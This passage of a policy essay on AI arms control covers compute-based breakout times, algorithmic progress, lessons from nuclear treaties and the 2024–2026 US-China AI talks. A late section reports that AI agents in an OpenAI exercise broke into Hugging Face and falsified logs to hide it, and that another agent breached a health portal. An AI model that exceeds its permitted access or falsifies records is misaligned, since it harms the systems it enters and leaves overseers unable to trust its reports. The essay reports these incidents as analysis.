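Daley's other remedy is to study possible evasions before they become political weapons. Both governments would agree in advance on which methods of cheating to test, and independent teams would repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results were. A panel trusted by both sides would handle the most sensitive work. The earthquake error of 1958 supports this idea. The Soviets had rightly challenged the American figures, but the analysis was so classified that several years passed before a review found the mistake.

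## Whether cheating would be found and stopped in time

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal measured adequate verification in time. American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, starting from what the deal let it keep. Before the deal, they put this breakout time at two to three months. They thought a year would be enough for other governments to notice a violation, agree on a response and carry it out:

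$$T_{\text{breakout}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

### How the Iran deal bought a year

The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type, out of the roughly 19,000 centrifuges it had. Iran could also keep up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process) enriched to at most 3.67%.

A rough calculation shows how these limits added up to a year. Engineers count the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Turning natural uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb takes about 5,400 units. The permitted stockpile already contained about 950 units of work, and each centrifuge did roughly 0.9 units a year, so Iran would have needed

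$$\frac{5{,}400-950}{5{,}060\times 0.9}\approx 1\ \text{year}$$

The stockpile limit mattered because about three-quarters of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade goes into reaching reactor grade. If Iran had kept the several tonnes of reactor-grade uranium it owned before the deal, the same 5,060 centrifuges could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about four months.

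The calculation leaves out the time needed to build a warhead and assumes that Iran would use plants the inspectors knew about. The deal provided for monitoring of uranium mills for 25 years and centrifuge production for 20, to make a secret plant harder to supply.

The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the Trump administration objected that the deal was too lenient and ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. The IAEA found that Iran kept complying at first. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits on its stockpile and level of enrichment. It was enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. By then it had done more than 95% of the work of making weapons-grade material. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Iran's breakout time was probably down to one or two weeks.

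Inspectors were in Iran throughout this period and reported each step, so the year's warning was not lost through a failure of detection. Nothing in the deal could make the United States stay, and once it left, the other members could not give Iran enough in return for keeping the limits.

### How long an AI violator would need

For AI the simplest breakout calculation divides the operations in a training run by the speed of the chips:

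$$t=\frac{C}{N\times r}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $N$ the number of chips and $r$ the useful operations each performs per second. For an H100 working at 16-bit precision, $r$ is about 5 × 10^14. Sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to reach the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach its ban at 10^24 FLOP. Both times are twice as long as with the 8-bit arithmetic assumed earlier. With 10,000 diverted chips, a violator would reach 10^24 FLOP in just over two days.

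The same draft gives a member five days to answer an inquiry about its conduct, so the run could end before the answer was due. Ten thousand chips is also a small number compared with past smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 66 times that much computing power into China by the end of 2025.

A run of 10^24 FLOP would not be a catastrophe by itself, since developers have already trained many larger models. The low limit leaves a margin, as the 3.67% enrichment limit did for Iran. A violator would need far more computation to surpass today's frontier models. Training a model like GPT-6 Astra, estimated earlier at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, would take two and a half years on 10,000 H100s or three months on 100,000.

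Recent evidence suggests that a violator might need less compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. It would take 10,000 H100s under eight months to perform 10^26 FLOP. A day later, backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

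Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could match it with 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but they illustrate the difficulty of basing a treaty's margin on numbers that companies usually keep secret.

These times cover only the final training run. A secret project would also need months to gather data, hire skilled staff and run many experiments, and its first attempt might fail. However, a government could do much of this preparation before it broke any rule, so inspectors shouldn't count on the extra time.

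### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Iran's centrifuges did not become several times more productive each year through better software. AI training does. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year. A newer estimate, by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), is about sixfold. If the yearly factor is $g$, the time until 10^22 FLOP achieves what once took 10^24 is

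$$t=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

which is about 4.2 years at threefold and 2.6 years at sixfold. By then, a developer could match a run that the MIRI draft forbids today without reaching the level that requires approval.

The effect on breakout time is just as large. The table shows how long a violator with H100s would need to match what a given amount of training compute achieves today.

| Training compute today | Chips | Time now | In two years, at threefold a year | In two years, at sixfold a year |
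|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 4 years | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6 hours | 90 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 7.6 months | 26 days | 6 days |
| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 2.5 years | 3.4 months | 26 days |

Lowering the limits every year would keep pace for a while. But the permitted cluster of 16 H100s would have to shrink to a single chip after two and a half years if the limit were divided by three each year, or after about 19 months if it were divided by six. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research.

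Their other reasons concern unexpected advances in AI research. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another jump like that could make an agreement unsafe with little warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI that needs far less computation than current methods.

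The table may overstate the danger from small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Rates of algorithmic progress measured at the frontier would then exaggerate what someone could do with 10^22 FLOP. Those rates also come from a period of enormous research spending by the industry, which a halt would cut.

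A limit on training computation also misses computation at inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were turning to "reasoning" at inference for new capabilities while governments were still writing rules about the scale of training. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step. Some of that gain comes from extra training, which a training limit does count.

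OpenAI's proposed alternative, a limit on how well a model predicts text, would miss more gains in capability. Kaplan's figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same prediction error, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower error, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on prediction error would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models hardly improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

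Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model, external auditors inside companies, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Another option is to limit the computing power used for research, without banning particular ideas. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their chips among uses, that an auditor check the figures, and that a cap then limit the share used to make models more capable. In their example, the share falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably too short and would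 use it to set up something more durable.

How much such a cap slows research depends on how far researchers can make up for missing chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

$$\text{rate of software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $K$ is the computing power for experiments. Reducing the share from 64% to 19% would slow progress by about 40% if the amount of labour stayed the same. That is a smaller loss than the 70% cut in chips might suggest, and more AI labour would reduce it further. Still, auditors can count chips, and nobody can count ideas.

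### Setting limits by breakout time

A violator could start from a downloaded model, since anyone can keep a copy, and the best of these models are close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a larger Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between a leading Chinese model and Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to American chips and models. On any of these figures, a secret project could start less than a year behind the frontier.

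A September 2026 proposal would take all of this into account by copying the reasoning behind the Iran deal. Governments would keep every possible violator two to three years away from AI that could do AI research on its own or help someone make a biological weapon, rather than forbid everything above a fixed amount of compute. The target is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict, and an estimate of three years might really mean one. Governments could reach it by restricting chips, models, or both. If a more efficient training method leaked, governments would tighten the limits to restore the lost time.

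This is a better target than a fixed FLOP threshold, which doesn't reflect that 10,000 missing chips are more dangerous when good models are freely available.

Breakout time is hard to measure for AI. The Iranian calculation used the physics of enrichment, which was the same for the United States and Iran. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much work it would take to get from today's models to dangerous ones. The proposal assumes that AI able to do its own research is only one to two years away at the current pace, so it would have to make breakout time longer than it is now. Someone who thinks the danger is ten years away would see no need for any limit yet, and each government could pick the estimate that suited it.

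The proposal would have companies delete some of their strongest models, including GPT-6. Deletion would achieve little while downloadable models are only three to nine months behind the strongest ones. It would also be very hard to verify, since a model is a file and a government could keep a copy on a few drives. Reducing the number of chips would achieve more, and inspectors could verify it.

The Iran nuclear deal suggests a way to use breakout time without arguing about it indefinitely. Its text sets limits in centrifuges, kilograms and percentages, which inspectors could check, rather than promising a year's warning. Officials had worked out beforehand what those limits implied for breakout time. Negotiators on AI could likewise use breakout estimates to choose a number of chips, write that number into the treaty and set dates for revising it.

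### What governments did about violations

Even a year's warning is useful only if governments act on it. In several nuclear cases, governments learned of a violation early enough to respond but failed to stop it.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb its reactor but feared a war that could devastate Seoul, and in 1994 the two governments agreed to freeze the programme instead. That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, said in January 2003 that only one day of its notice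 period remained, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

Fourteen years passed between the first evidence of North Korea's cheating and its first nuclear test. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, cites the "crippling sanctions" on North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a country that defies a ban. The sanctions may have discouraged others, but North Korea kept its weapons. That is a bad precedent for a ban that fails if even one country evades it.

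The draft closes the loophole that North Korea used, because a departing member must help disable its large clusters and the others may still act against it afterwards. These rules would work against most countries. But if the United States or China left, only the other could make it comply, and even that might fail.

Russia's breach of the INF Treaty shows that a country can also cheat by splitting a banned project into tests that each look legal. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade. According to Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, Russia first fired it to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then to less than 500 km from a mobile one. Together, the tests produced a mobile missile with a banned range. An AI developer might similarly split up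 its training runs, so a treaty's limits would need to apply to the total training behind a model.

American intelligence detected the violation anyway. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, but Russia denied it and did not return to compliance despite five years of protests and sanctions. The United States then withdrew, which freed it to build similar missiles but also removed the limit on Russia. In a two-party treaty, the injured side's strongest legal remedy is often to end the agreement, and threatening to do so works only if the violator values the treaty more than the weapon.

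Smaller disputes were easier to resolve. START I set up a commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts that met privately several times a year, and Wasil and colleagues report that it resolved the disagreements that arose. AI monitors will produce many false alarms, so a treaty would need a similar private forum to resolve them. But such a commission cannot deal with a government that has decided to stop cooperating. New START had a similar body, which stopped meeting in October 2021 when Russia would no longer attend.

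The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which can start 12 hours after notification, but no member has ever used it. Governments may fear that inspectors will find nothing, that the accused country will retaliate, or that the inspection will reveal the source of their suspicions.

Stronger evidence did not bring a quick response either. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and that October investigators from the UN and the convention's inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed renewing their mandate. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attack. An AI treaty with a similar delay would not stop a violator who needed only eight months.

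The Iran deal had a clever way around vetoes, known as snapback. If a participant in the deal complained that Iran was seriously in breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and no member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, so the episode offers little evidence about whether snapback can deter a violation.

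Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the Executive Council has to agree before it can confirm a violation. The draft could instead follow the Iranian rule, with access to new chips ending after an unresolved complaint unless the Council voted to continue it. This would shorten the decision, which is the slowest step in most of these cases. But it would also let either leading power disrupt the other's AI industry with a false complaint, which is probably why neither would accept the rule for itself.

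### Countries outside the treaty

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could hold back countries that refuse to join. If the United States, China and their close allies took part, they would control nearly every step in making advanced chips. Non-members could not buy new chips or rent chips in member countries, and their existing chips would wear out. The coalition would also refuse to import AI services from non-members and forbid its citizens to help them with banned research. The draft's provisions for sanctions and force would remain as a last resort.

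Nuclear exporters never had as much control as the countries in the AI chip supply chain have now. Pakistan and North Korea could both obtain uranium and learn to enrich it, but no country outside the present supply chain is close to making a leading AI chip. The argument is therefore strong for the first years of a treaty, if every country with a large stock of chips has joined.

Over a longer period, whether cheating would be stopped in time depends on how well people can do AI research with few chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put the Chinese companies about 13 months behind. Training on the outputs of American models recovers about half of that lag. If the same relation between computing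 power and lag held for a country with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power, it would be about 22 months behind. That is a short time for a halt meant to last decades, although a country that could not buy more chips or copy newer models would fall further behind than this suggests.

Tadepalli's model gives a more encouraging result. With the same amount of research labour and a hundredth of the computing power, a country would make software progress at about an eighth of the leaders' rate. If the leaders' methods now improve sixfold a year, the country's would improve by about 25% a year, and a hundredfold gain would take about 20 years instead of 2.6. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the data behind their models, and neither accounts for AI systems supplying much of the research labour.

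Non-members could also use better training methods without running the experiments themselves if researchers in member countries kept publishing them. Chip controls therefore hold back non-members for much longer if members also restrict research. The team adds that even a few experts who moved to a non-member could make a large difference. The draft proposes paying researchers to take up safer work, which would make them more expensive for such a country to hire.

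## Whether the United States and China have reasons to accept limits

Chip controls can hold back other countries only if the United States and China both apply them. Neither can make the other do so, so each needs its own reasons to accept limits. There are three relevant cases from the Cold War: an American plan that failed in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb; the agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962; and those that followed rough equality between American and Soviet missile forces around 1970.

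### When nuclear rivals agreed

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up only once the system was working.

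Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out inspections. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

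Baruch asked Moscow to stop its programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs and would always know how to make more. A better timetable might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and did not want to open his country to foreigners. But the plan gave him an easy reason to refuse. A freeze on AI development today would invite the same objection from Beijing, because American companies would keep their better models and much larger stock of chips. The MIRI draft avoids one of Baruch's problems, though, by giving China a veto.

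The Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962, at a time when messages between President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The crisis gave both leaders a reason to settle, but their negotiators also had five years of work to draw on. Once they had set aside the dispute over underground tests, the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

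When the test ban was agreed in 1963, the United States had seven or eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so rivals don't need to be equal to agree on limits. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the ban would prolong the American technological lead. The Soviet Union could accept the ban because it could keep testing underground and building missiles.

Soviet leaders had backed down in the Cuban missile crisis from a position of weakness, and a Soviet diplomat reportedly told an American negotiator that this would never happen again. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. SALT I, signed in 1972, allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 of these missiles and the United States 1,054, though the United States had about twice as many long-range warheads. Neither government could any longer expect to gain a lead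 that would let it fight a nuclear war safely.

Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for SALT I, but parity could also explain it. The missile freeze that Moscow rejected in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, which was gone by 1972. Satellite surveillance and the missile balance changed in the same few years, so we can't tell from SALT I which mattered more.

### Doubt as an opening

Fear and the military balance do not explain the timing of every agreement. In *Enemies in Agreement* (February 2026), Vaynman looks to domestic politics for the rest of the explanation. She collected about 225 formal agreements since 1713, which makes arms control only slightly more common than war between states. The count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so not all of the agreements are bargains of the kind an AI treaty would need.

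Her argument is that political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less sure what it will do next, and that this doubt can help. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat signs nothing. One that is 90% sure of the rival's restraint can rely on an informal understanding. Doubt is greatest at 50%, and a move toward the middle from either end makes a formal agreement more likely:

- **Hedging.** Governments that used to trust each other become less sure and write their understanding down, with light monitoring such as an exchange of reports.
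- **Risking.** A government that expected cheating begins to think restraint is possible. It takes a chance on a deal, but only with intensive monitoring.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival would cheat, $\tau$ the chance that monitoring catches it in time, and $m$ the cost of monitoring. Suppose a deal is worth 1 if the rival keeps it, −1 if the rival cheats undetected, and nothing if the cheating comes to light early. The expected value of the deal is then

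$$V=(1-p)-p(1-\tau)-m$$

With invented figures for the inspections, an 80% chance of catching a cheat at a cost of 0.1, the results are:

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value without monitoring | Value with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.8 | −0.18 | No deal |
| 50% | 0 | 0.3 | A deal with inspections |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.78 | Informal restraint |

Vaynman's best-known example is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and so how much verification to demand. Soviet officials also had doubts. A December 1986 memo for Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers discussed Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in that year's midterm elections. The two countries signed the treaty three months after the Miami meeting.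 Vaynman also studies India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt.

In the INF case, doubt is hard to separate from growing trust because Gorbachev was in fact changing Soviet policy. Political upheaval is also far more common than arms control, so it can only create opportunities, which governments may not use.

Together these cases suggest four conditions that make limits more likely:

1. Both governments fear the same danger.
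2. Neither expects a lasting lead.
3. A shock makes the danger urgent or upsets old beliefs about the rival.
4. Leaders can deliver what they promise.

How far the United States and China meet them is clearest from what the two have said and signed since 2024.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi authorised talks on AI after meeting near San Francisco in late 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, calls the Geneva meeting in-depth, professional and constructive.

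In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither side offered a way to check it. Both also gave up little by agreeing, since no government had wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

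The dialogue stopped when President Trump took office in January 2025. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived it. At a summit in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks between their governments. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described a shared concern about terrorists and criminals misusing AI.

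The two governments also promised a relationship of "strategic stability", a term that during the Cold War usually meant that neither side could gain from striking first. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares their summaries of the summit and finds that they meant different things by the term, with the United States presenting a list of deals and China a doctrine.

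The first round of the new dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The seventh of the eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

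The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two items but calls the first the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Despite the name, the dialogue is about AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese text uses "AI".

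Trump ruled out a slowdown the day after the summit, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and said he didn't want to "open it up". Before the summit he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's more measured call to keep AI under human control.

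In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected.

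Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

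The understanding would go further than the Lima sentence, which covers only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it in several ways during one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" and also that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own target once a general had approved the operation. Without a text, nobody can tell which version Xi accepted.

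United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, said the next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November and that officials were preparing it within the same trade negotiations. That may make the dialogue fragile, because the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) reported in late November that Washington was planning new tariffs on China and others. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

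| Subject | What exists in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' written summaries from 2024 |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments' written lists from September 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both written lists, without a definition of "incident" |
| Memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces | A Chinese statement that they will conclude it "as soon as possible" |
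| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's stated expectation |
| Human involvement in other military decisions | Bessent's spoken account |
| Limits on training, chips or the pace of development | Nothing; Trump has publicly refused to slow down |

China has not refused limits as bluntly as Trump has, but it has not offered to limit its own frontier companies either. Trump says that China, like him, wants to leave AI alone, but this is only his account. China openly rejects American control over its supply of chips.

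### Which dangers the two governments share

Both governments say they fear that terrorists and criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent said in May that the point of a protocol was to keep powerful models from "non-state actors". According to the Fudan analysis, this focus is a way for Washington to move the talks from military rivalry toward a threat both countries can agree on.

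Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also recommends starting there. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests that the two countries list the kinds of infrastructure that should always be off limits to AI-enabled cyberattacks. She thinks they could also compare ways of testing models. She would begin with named contact points in the relevant agencies rather than a full hotline, because much of the expertise is in companies and universities while the authority to handle a crisis is in government.

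A treaty motivated by fear of terrorists differs from one motivated by fear of losing control of AI. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty because both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, and they went on building their own arsenals. An AI agreement against misuse could likewise leave both countries free to train larger models. It would also restrict China more, because Chinese companies release the strongest models that anyone can download, and keeping those from criminals would mean releasing fewer of them. Bessent already blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks.

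A halt requires both governments to fear the AI systems themselves. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, found that Chinese officials regarded loss of control as abstract, because their country was concentrating on using AI in industry. There are signs that this view is changing. Xiao notes that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence and safety testing. Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at a Shanghai conference in July to AI safety, and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

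But Chinese officials may not mean the same thing by "human control" as people who fear superintelligence do. They could mean censorship, or an officer's authority over a weapon, as much as the alignment of a future model. Xiao notes that Beijing has not yet said publicly what it wants from the dialogue, which leaves Washington to set much of the agenda.

### Whether either government expects to stay ahead

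Trump says "whoever wins SI wins", according to a report from a White House press conference (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). If he is right, the leader has no reason to stop. Bessent also argues that American laboratories have to stay at the frontier for defense, because the best protection against dangerous models is a better model. Both men speak as American officials did before the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity.

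Estimates of the American lead vary. Trump's range from one year to two. The Fudan analysis cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March on a test where people vote for the better of two answers. The gap in computing power is much wider than either figure suggests. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, says some leaders of Chinese laboratories doubt they will ever catch up.

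A small lead seems to make talking easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times that confidence in the American lead gives Trump more leeway to approve discussions. He still calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel, according to VOA, that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship can bear.

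Limits are harder to agree on than talks because each design favours one side. If a treaty capped the computation in any training run, Chinese companies could eventually catch up. If it froze each country's stock of chips, the American advantage in computing power would become permanent. Bessent says "we must stay ahead", which rules out the cap. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in September that fairness between the two countries means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", which rules out the freeze. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which quotes him, appeared in the Los Angeles Times as part of a paid supplement from Chinese state media.

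SALT I dealt with a similar problem by letting the Soviet Union keep more missiles and the United States keep more warheads, so each government could tell its generals that it had done well. An AI treaty might let the United States keep more chips for running existing models while both countries accepted the same limit on training. Nobody has yet proposed such a trade in the official talks.

Beijing also looks to chips for proof of good faith, and the Fudan analysis calls them the most "readily verifiable" test of sincerity in the AI dialogue. The US conditions for buying Nvidia's H200 include a payment to the US government and testing on American soil. According to the analysis, China is reluctant to accept them because it fears tampering and because doing so would concede that Washington makes the rules. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) say that Washington asked for AI talks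 because it is afraid of losing its lead, and that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

Sullivan says Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Dodge and Hochberg say that China favours controls because it is behind. Both could be true, since a country that is behind gains from limits on the leader but loses from limits on itself. Neither government yet believes that the race has no winner. Soviet and American leaders came to believe this about nuclear weapons only after each side could destroy the other no matter who struck first. The nearest equivalent for AI would be strong evidence that nobody can control the most advanced systems, because a lead in building them would then be worth little.

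### Whether the incidents of 2026 worked like the Cuban crisis

During an OpenAI safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Xiao reports that an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, helped contain them. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal.

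These events and Mythos led to some cooperation. The US administration had dropped the Geneva dialogue but reopened it within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and by September the two governments had agreed on an incident channel. The hotline between Washington and Moscow took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The events also gave the channel a practical use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent getting into computers in the other country without permission would likely trigger a notification.

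The channel isn't a working hotline yet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither government has said which incidents it would use the channel for or what it would tell the other. Triolo points out that both countries would first need laws requiring their AI companies to report incidents. The 1963 hotline was simpler because the leaders at each end controlled the weapons, whereas a government may learn about an AI incident from a company, some time after it happens.

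The comparison with 1962 is weak when it comes to limits. During the Cuban crisis, two leaders faced the possible destruction of their countries within days, through their own decisions. The agents of 2026 caused little lasting harm and did not set the United States and China against each other. Negotiators in 1963 also had a draft test ban that they could finish by leaving out its hardest part. No government has proposed a similar draft for AI.

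A shock can also speed up a race, as the Cuban missile crisis sped up Soviet missile production. After Mythos, American officials wanted a channel to Beijing, but they also became more determined to have the strongest models for defence. After a worse incident, such as one country's AI agents shutting down a hospital in the other, the victim might believe it was an accident and want limits, or take it for an attack and want revenge. Xiao worries most about the second possibility, because distrustful governments would have little time to tell a fault from an attack. Reducing that risk is a good reason to finish the incident channel, even if it never leads to a treaty.

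### Leaders who can deliver

Kennedy won the Senate's consent to the test ban by 80 votes to 19. Carter signed the SALT II treaty with Moscow in 1979 but had to shelve it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A leader's signature is therefore more valuable to a rival if the treaty can survive domestic opposition and international crises.

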